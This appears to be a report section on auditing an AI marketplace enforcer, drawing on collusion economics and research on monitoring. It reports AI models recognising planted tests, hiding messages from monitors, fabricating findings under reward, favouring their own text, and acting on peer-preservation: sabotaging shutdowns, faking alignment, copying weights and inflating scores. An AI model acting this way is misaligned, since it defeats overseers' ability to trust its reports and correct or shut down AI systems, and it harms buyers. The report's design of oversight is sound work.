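### Random audits of unflagged sessions

In the earlier example, the marketplace's monitor misses 200 of the 1,000 violations that occur each day. They are somewhere among 949,250 unflagged sessions, so about one unflagged session in 4,750 contains a violation. If the marketplace reviews n of these sessions at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

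1 − (1 − 200/949,250)ⁿ

To make this 95%, n has to be about 14,200. At five minutes per session, that is a day's work for 148 people. The sample would contain three violations on average, which is too few for a good estimate of the total. Estimating the total to within 50% would take roughly 70,000 reviews.

The marketplace could spread the 14,200 reviews over a month, which would take about five people. But if a model update then made the enforcer miss more violations, the marketplace might not notice for weeks.

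Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly see a violation in one honest session in 1,000, the sample will produce about 14 false discoveries along with the three real ones. The marketplace can have a second person check all 17. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a similar method for checking removals, in which two people may label the same item and a third settles any disagreement.

A risk score can greatly reduce the number of reviews needed to find a miss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it. If such a score placed 150 of the marketplace's 200 misses among the 50,000 riskiest unflagged sessions, reviewing about 1,000 of those sessions at random would give a 95% chance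 of finding at least one miss.

But the marketplace should also sample the other 899,250 sessions, because they contain the violations that the monitor missed and that received low risk scores. If it reviews one in 50 of the risky sessions and one in 1,000 of the rest, it can estimate the total number of misses by counting each miss found in the first group as 50 and each one in the second as 1,000. This takes about 1,900 reviews a day. The estimate is right on average but unstable, because each miss found in the low-risk group adds 1,000 to it.

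The marketplace also has to decide what to sample. Facebook (2019) explains that it samples views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. This measures how much violating content people see, including content that nobody detected or reported. Google's *Transparency Report* describes a similar measure for YouTube. For the marketplace, sampling buyers' views would focus the audit on the most widely read claims, and the audit would be less likely to include a lie told to one buyer in a private chat, even if that buyer lost thousands of dollars.

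### Planted test cases

The marketplace can also stage violations and see whether the enforcer flags them. For example, a decoy seller might tell a decoy buyer that a splash-proof battery is waterproof to ten metres. If the enforcer's true positive rate is 80%, 300 such tests would estimate it to within about five percentage points. The marketplace already knows which of these sessions contain violations, so nobody has to search through thousands of honest sessions to find them. It can also plant honest sessions to test for false alarms.

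Unlike random audits, these tests can only measure how well the enforcer detects the kinds of violations that the marketplace has thought to plant. If sellers invent a new way to mislead buyers, the enforcer may pass every test and still miss it.

The results are also misleading if the enforcer recognises the tests. Decoy sellers may have new accounts, no past orders or unusually tidy conversations. Suppose the enforcer recognises half of the planted violations and flags all of those, but flags only 60% of the violations it thinks are real. The tests would show a true positive rate of 80%, although the real rate is 60%. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because an enforcer trained on earlier tests might have learned that tidy conversations from new accounts usually contain violations.

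To make the tests harder to recognise, the marketplace can copy real violations from past cases, change the product and the wording, and use decoy accounts with a normal trading history. It can then test whether a separate model can tell the planted sessions from real ones. If that model does better than chance, the enforcer might too. If it doesn't, the enforcer could still be using a clue the other model missed, so the marketplace should sometimes compare the test results with those of a random audit.

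### Who checks the auditors

AI systems can do much of this auditing, but then the marketplace needs to know whether those systems are accurate. Meta faces the same problem. In March 2026 it said that it was starting to use more advanced AI for enforcement and would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If both systems fail to recognise the same kind of violation, Meta will neither remove it nor count it, and the reported prevalence will be too low. (Auditors may also become too close to those they audit, which is a separate problem.)

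A company can have outsiders check its enforcement figures. In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), outside accountants concluded that its enforcement figures for late 2021 were fairly stated under specified criteria. Such an audit checks whether the company followed its stated method, but the method itself may be poor. Outsiders can also find errors by comparing a company's own publications. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes how accidentally opening the wrong quarterly file from Meta led to the discovery that 113 of the 2,633 quantities in two of the company's files didn't match.

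The marketplace doesn't need an endless series of auditors, because each one can check far fewer cases than the last. In about 25 hours, an outside reviewer could recheck every violation the audit found and 300 of the sessions it cleared. If all 300 were innocent, the marketplace could be fairly confident that the auditors had wrongly cleared no more than 1% of sessions. But only one session in 4,750 contains a miss, which is far below 1%, so the outside reviewer should also plant known violations in the auditors' sample.

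### How much people can review

Expert panels can hear only a tiny share of cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. A panel like this is best used to settle what a rule means, because the enforcer can then apply that interpretation to many other cases.

One correction can also reverse many penalties at once. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its software removes every copy. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how one reviewer's mistake led the software to remove copies of a cartoon of police violence in Colombia. The Board urged Meta to recheck images when users often won appeals against their removal, and Meta later built a system to detect spikes in successful appeals. The marketplace could group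 appeals by the reason for the penalty. If the enforcer had suspended 4,000 sellers because it misunderstood "refurbished", one reviewer could correct the interpretation and software could restore all the sellers.

The remaining workload depends on the penalty. If the marketplace suspends sellers only when three independent monitors agree, it suspends up to 637 a day, 125 of them wrongly. If all the innocent sellers and a tenth of the guilty ones appeal, reviewers receive about 176 cases a day. At half an hour per case, that takes 11 reviewers.

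If the marketplace sends a warning whenever two monitors agree, it sends 3,138 a day. If agents automatically appealed every warning, the marketplace would need 196 people to review the appeals at half an hour each, but only 13 at two minutes each. To shorten reviews, an AI system could summarise the evidence on each warning and recommend a decision, leaving a person to make it.

A reviewer who sees hundreds of mostly correct recommendations a day may start approving them without reading the evidence. To detect this, the marketplace can plant appeals with recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many each reviewer corrects.

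## Collusion between the enforcer and the agents it polices

Suppose an audit finds that the marketplace's enforcer misses 20% of violations overall, but 70% of those by one large operator's agents. The operator may be paying the enforcer's supplier to overlook these violations. The enforcer may also be lenient towards the agents without anyone having arranged it, perhaps because they run on the same language model as the enforcer and write the way it does. Or the enforcer and the agents may make the same mistake about batteries, so that the enforcer fails to flag their false claims.

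Paying for silence is *collusion* in the ordinary sense, meaning coordination that benefits the participants and defeats the purpose of the rules. Leniency can have the same effect without any agreement. A shared error involves no coordination, though buyers lose just as much. The marketplace has to know which of these has happened, because fining the supplier might stop secret payments but wouldn't correct a false belief.

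### Paying a supervisor to stay silent

The standard economic model of this problem comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, working paper 1985, published 1986). It has three levels. An *agent* does the work, a *principal* pays for it but can't see how well the agent does it, and a *supervisor* can see more and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and a production engineer inspects a sample and tells the firm how many parts in it were faulty. In the marketplace, the company is the principal, the enforcer's supplier is the supervisor, and a seller is the agent.

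If the firm could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, it could get truthful reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, since the engineer would have no reason to lie. Once the worker can pay in secret, a fixed salary no longer works, because the engineer gains from any payment and loses nothing by understating the faults. In Tirole's simplest case, where the firm sees only that the parts arrived, the reports become worthless and the firm would do better not to hire an engineer. The firm can recover some of the value if it later observes something related to quality, such as customer returns, and ties the engineer's pay to that.

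The hidden payment is often something other than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. An AI enforcer has no bank account, but an operator whose agents it polices could reward its supplier by buying the supplier's other products. An operator that buys $2 million of computing from the supplier each year may get lenient enforcement without asking for it. Language models can also hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, so reading their conversations may not reveal a deal.

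The supplier can also take payment to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes between this and hiding a finding. An enforcer that never opens a seller's sessions has no finding to hide, and every report it files is true. To detect this kind of collusion, the marketplace needs its own record of which sessions the enforcer read.

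A short calculation gives the price of honesty. If a report would cost the agent L, the agent will pay up to L to prevent it. Secret payments usually lose value on the way, because the parties have to disguise them, so suppose that each dollar is worth only a fraction k to the supervisor. The supervisor can then gain up to kL by staying silent, and will report honestly only if

reward for each reported violation ≥ k × L

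If a suspension costs a seller $1,000 and k is 0.5, the reward has to be at least $500. A marketplace that raises the penalty to $10,000 because it catches few violations has to raise the reward to $5,000. It can lower the reward it needs to pay by making payments harder to disguise, for example by forbidding the supplier to do other business with sellers. If that cut k to 0.1, a reward of $100 would be enough for the $1,000 suspension.

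In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) calculate what happens if the principal does nothing about corruption. In their example, the fine is $10,000 and enforcers catch 11% of offenders, so the law deters anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offence. Corrupt enforcers take $7,000 from each offender they catch instead of reporting them. They also take $7,000 from innocent people by threatening to report them falsely, and an innocent person is 30% as likely to pay as an offender. Because offending now costs less and obeying the law costs more, the law deters only people who would gain less than $539.

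### Rewards and false accusations

A supplier that receives $500 for each violation its enforcer reports can also collect the reward for violations that never happened. If the supplier controls the only record of what the enforcer saw, it can fabricate the evidence too. If the marketplace uncovers 20% of fabricated reports, takes back the reward and fines the supplier $1,000, a fabricated report still earns the supplier an average of 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $1,000 = $200. With this reward and fine, fabrication stops being profitable only if the marketplace uncovers at least a third of fabricated reports.

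Catching side payments reduces the reward needed to keep the supplier honest. Suppose the marketplace uncovers one payment in ten, cancels it and fines each side $1,000. A seller will still offer up to $1,000, which is worth $500 to the supplier. The supplier gets that $500 nine times in ten and pays the fine one time in ten, for an average gain of $350. The reward can therefore fall to $350, and the marketplace has to uncover only about 26% of fabrications.

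Sometimes no reward deters both bribery and false accusations. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best choice is then either the highest reward that doesn't encourage false accusations or the lowest one that stops bribery. They also conclude that the state shouldn't punish enforcers who extort money from innocent people, because an enforcer that can't safely demand money may file the false report and collect the reward, which hurts the victim more. Khalil, Lawarree and Yun (2010), in *Bribery versus extortion*, argue that it may be best to tolerate some bribery to avoid extortion, because the person paying a bribe has at least broken the rules. The same reasoning favours a low reward in the marketplace, where an honest seller has little protection against an enforcer that also writes the evidence.

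Rewards can lead an AI enforcer to make false accusations even if its supplier is honest, because developers train models with rewards. Rosu and Wang's auditor, for example, learned to fabricate findings although nobody had bribed or threatened it. A marketplace that trains an enforcer by rewarding it for every violation it finds should expect the same result.

In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler considered how to pay enforcers so that they refuse bribes. Their options included a reward and a bond, which is money that the enforcer deposits and loses if it turns out to be corrupt. They also argued that well-paid enforcers are less corrupt if somebody supervises them, because they have more to lose. Suppose a company supplies an enforcer AI under a contract worth $100,000 more to it than its next best business, and each secret payment it takes has a 2% chance of ending the contract. The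 supplier would lose on average by taking any payment worth less than $2,000. A $100,000 bond would raise that threshold to $4,000. The supplier has no reason to invent violations under either arrangement, because neither the contract nor the bond depends on how many the enforcer finds. But high pay doesn't deter bribery if there is no chance of discovery.

### Models that favour their own writing

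Most of the evidence on leniency without a deal comes from tests in which language models judge answers to questions. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines *self-preference* as a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. The size of the effect varies widely. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The difference ranged from −38% to +90% on ArenaHard, a standard set of requests, and from −21% to +56% on the researchers' own dataset. The negative figures mean that some models rated themselves lower than other judges did.

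One possible cause is that models recognise their own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 could sometimes identify their own outputs, and models that did this better also favoured themselves more. This is a correlation, and something else might explain both. *UDA* suggests that models may simply favour a familiar style. If so, an enforcer would also be lenient towards a seller who copied that style.

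A model might also rate its own answers highly because they are good. Comparing its ratings with other judges' ratings partly controls for this, but the other judges may share its tastes.

The effect of the obvious remedy, hiding the author's name, is hard to predict. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels can bias a judge in either direction. *UDA* reports that large models favoured their own answers less when they saw real names, while smaller models favoured theirs more.

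None of these experiments tested enforcement. Preferring one answer to another is different from clearing a false claim, especially if the enforcer can check the claim against a data sheet. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in warned that their AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they studied, but most of those agents ran on a different model from the analysts. The marketplace could test its own enforcer directly by having several models rewrite 300 known violations without changing the false claims, then checking whether the enforcer flags fewer of those rewritten by its own model.

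### Models that protect other models

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published evidence of what they call *peer-preservation*, in which a model acts to protect another model without being asked. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes how the researchers put seven models in situations where obeying an order would shut down another AI agent. In one situation, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

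The abstract of *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models it lists, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, protected peers in some way. They deliberately introduced errors, changed system settings to prevent a shutdown, pretended to share their overseers' aims, or copied a model's parameters elsewhere. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* also lists inflating scores as a way models shield one another. Score inflation is the closest of these to an enforcer's work, because an enforcer that knows a bad verdict will get another agent shut down could report a better one.

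How often a model protects a peer from shutdown depends heavily on their past dealings. According to The Slop, a news site, Gemini 3 Flash tampered with shutdown mechanisms nearly 100% of the time for a peer it trusted and 35% of the time for one that had been hostile to it. The 35% rate is hard to explain if models protect only useful partners, since a hostile peer isn't one.

Fortune (2026) reported several explanations from the researchers. Models may have learned from human writing that people protect one another, or they may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The researchers also raised the possibility of "AI solidarity", but Peter Wallich, a researcher not involved in the study, urged caution about that idea. A more ordinary explanation is that a model may hesitate before any deletion it can't undo. It may also treat a fictional company and a colleague facing deletion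 as a story, and act as characters in such stories usually do.

A marketplace mostly fines sellers or orders them to reword claims, and neither penalty deletes an agent. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how the enforcer behaves in its daily work. The marketplace could test this by showing the enforcer the same violations several times and changing only the stated consequence, from a rewording order to permanent deletion. If the enforcer flags fewer violations as the consequences get worse, the marketplace can stop telling it the consequences. The enforcer would then report only the probability of a violation, and a separate program would choose the penalty.

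### Shared mistakes

An enforcer can also miss a violation because it makes the same mistake as the seller. Suppose a language model wrongly treats "splash-proof" and "waterproof" as synonyms. A selling agent that runs on this model may unintentionally mislead buyers by calling a splash-proof product waterproof, and an enforcer that runs on the same model will approve the claim.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If fifteen models were each right only 75% of the time but made independent mistakes, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least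 one of the fifteen models was right, but a vote can't identify which one to trust.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option may be especially tempting or the answer key may be wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets out a measure that accounts for this. It calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong. It then compares that rate with a baseline estimated partly from how often other models' wrong answers coincide.

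Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. Both are wrong in 4% of cases and at least one is wrong in 36%, so both are wrong in 11% of the cases where either is. If other models that get the same questions wrong give matching wrong answers 60% of the time, we would expect this pair to give the same wrong answer in about 7% of those cases. A higher rate suggests that the pair has something in common, which helps the marketplace choose a second enforcer. But buyers are no better off if the agreement comes from a mistake that many models make, because both enforcers still miss the violation.

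Using an enforcer and agents from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models. Two related models from Meta gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But the figure was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. Known features of the models explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in how often pairs agreed on errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a better enforcer may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common with other models.

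Confidence doesn't reliably identify these errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were often confident about the wrong answers they shared. All four models tested missed six of the 46 science questions. The sample was small, and the overlap was not statistically significant in at least one comparison, so the larger studies are better evidence that different companies' models share errors.

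### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on making inspectors independent comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many industrial plants there have had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

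The researchers took 473 plants in two regions and randomly placed about half in the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid him or her a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees (about $900), while the other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. The usual price was often below the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking them. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings.

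Near the end of the experiment, the colleges re-checked plants in both groups:

| | Plants chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked dust readings just below the legal limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors apparently invented figures that were legal but not suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution when the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

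Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Capping a few extreme readings reduces this figure to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above that limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began, which is some evidence of its effect, but something else might have changed at the same time. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, re-checks do little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and a high fee does little if a plant can secretly add to it.

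### Assigning and re-checking enforcers

Independent testers of AI agents could easily end up in the position of Gujarat's old auditors. If the electronics shop chooses and pays the tester that certifies its selling agent, the tester has a reason to be lenient. The marketplace could instead collect a fixed fee from every seller, assign testers at random, and have someone else repeat one test in five. If each test costs $100, the repeats add only $20 per seller on average.

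Random assignment can also protect the enforcer from bribery. Suppose the marketplace uses enforcers from five suppliers and sends each session to one of them at random. A seller that pays one supplier would still face an enforcer from another supplier in 80% of its sessions. Tirole argued that long relationships help people sustain secret deals, and that this may explain why organisations use consultants and move civil servants around. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes rotating both the models that oversee agents and the agents' partners. However, Weng and colleagues found that different models often disagree about identical cases, so two shops with the same listing could get different verdicts. The marketplace can reduce this problem by giving every enforcer the same decided cases to follow.

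Random assignment doesn't help with shared errors if all five suppliers build on the same model. The marketplace should choose enforcers that miss different violations. To measure this, it could plant 300 violations and record which ones each enforcer misses. If two enforcers each miss 60 and their errors are independent, about 12 violations should get past both. If 45 get past both, the second enforcer catches only 15 of the 60 that the first missed, and a less accurate enforcer with different weaknesses might catch more of them.

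Paying enforcers for accuracy can make shared errors worse. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the pollution again, so the auditors couldn't earn more by agreeing on a false result. If the marketplace re-checks an enforcer with a similar model, both may clear the same false claim, and the supplier then receives an accuracy bonus for the error. At least some of the re-checks should therefore rely on a person, the manufacturer's data or a physical test of the battery.

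Pay also affects the supplier more directly than it affects the model. A human auditor in Gujarat could decide to be more careful after learning about the bonus. An AI enforcer usually behaves differently only after its supplier retrains it, changes its instructions or replaces it, so the marketplace should pay for accuracy over a period long enough for the supplier to make such changes.

### Leniency for the first to confess

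Competition authorities use *leniency programmes* to break up secret cartels. The first member to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while later ones get smaller reductions or none. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. MAN, a member of the cartel, had revealed it and received full immunity, avoiding a fine of about €1.2 billion.

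The marketplace could make the same offer to suppliers and operators. Suppose a secret deal is worth $400 to each side, the marketplace has a 10% chance of discovering it, and the fine is $1,000. If both sides stay silent, each gains $300 on average. If one side confesses, it gives up the deal but pays no fine, while the other pays the full fine. Either side does better by confessing if it thinks the other is more than 23% likely to confess. The offer can end a deal that the marketplace would probably not have discovered.

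This calculation assumes that both sides know about the deal, so leniency programmes can work only against deliberate deals. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* points out that an agent may learn to collude through training without representing what it does as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess. An enforcer that favours familiar writing or shares a seller's false belief also has nothing to confess.

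Rewards for confessing can also invite abuse. Two parties could collude repeatedly and take turns confessing to collect immunity or a bounty. To prevent this, the marketplace could offer immunity without a bounty and give it to each verified operator only once. It would also need to check every confession against its own records, because a supplier might try to harm a seller by falsely confessing to a deal with it.

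### Attribution, changing identities and useful cooperation

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* is a conceptual paper without experiments. It identifies several ways in which methods for preventing collusion among people fit AI badly, including the difficulty of attribution. Investigators can often trace a cartel to particular people and their messages. But if an AI enforcer repeatedly clears one operator's agents, the cause might be an instruction, something in the enforcer's training data, or a tendency that nobody intended.

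The marketplace can narrow down the cause if it stores the sessions and can run the enforcer's model itself. It can first rerun the model on violations the supplier never reported. If the model now flags most of them, someone probably suppressed the original reports. (A few differences prove little, because models sometimes change their verdicts on identical reruns.) If the model misses them again, the marketplace can change the writing style, the seller's name or the stated penalty. If the verdict changes, that suggests leniency. If it doesn't, the marketplace can ask the model a plain factual question, such as whether a splash-proof battery survives ten metres under water. A wrong answer points to a shared error. All of these tests need access to the model, which the supplier could refuse, so the marketplace should require access in the contract.

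Agents that can change identities can escape penalties. This also undermines leniency, because immunity means little to an agent that has no punishment to fear. If a supplier replaces its enforcer model after a scandal, the marketplace can't tell from the old model's record whether the new one is honest. Contracts, bonds and fines should therefore apply to the supplier, whichever model it uses.

The hardest problem is telling collusion from useful cooperation. Agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and the marketplace may have no example of normal behaviour to compare them with. Enforcers and sellers also have good reasons to communicate. For example, if the shop's agent asks whether "lasts all day" is acceptable, the enforcer can help buyers by suggesting a number of hours instead. That conversation may look much like one in which the enforcer harms buyers by explaining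 how to phrase a false claim so that no monitor flags it.

Banning all contact would prevent useful advice as well as harmful advice. The marketplace could instead record every answer, give the same answer to any seller that asks, and publish the answers that many sellers need. An operator would then have little reason to pay for advice that its rivals can read, and an auditor could check whether some sellers were getting help that others were not.
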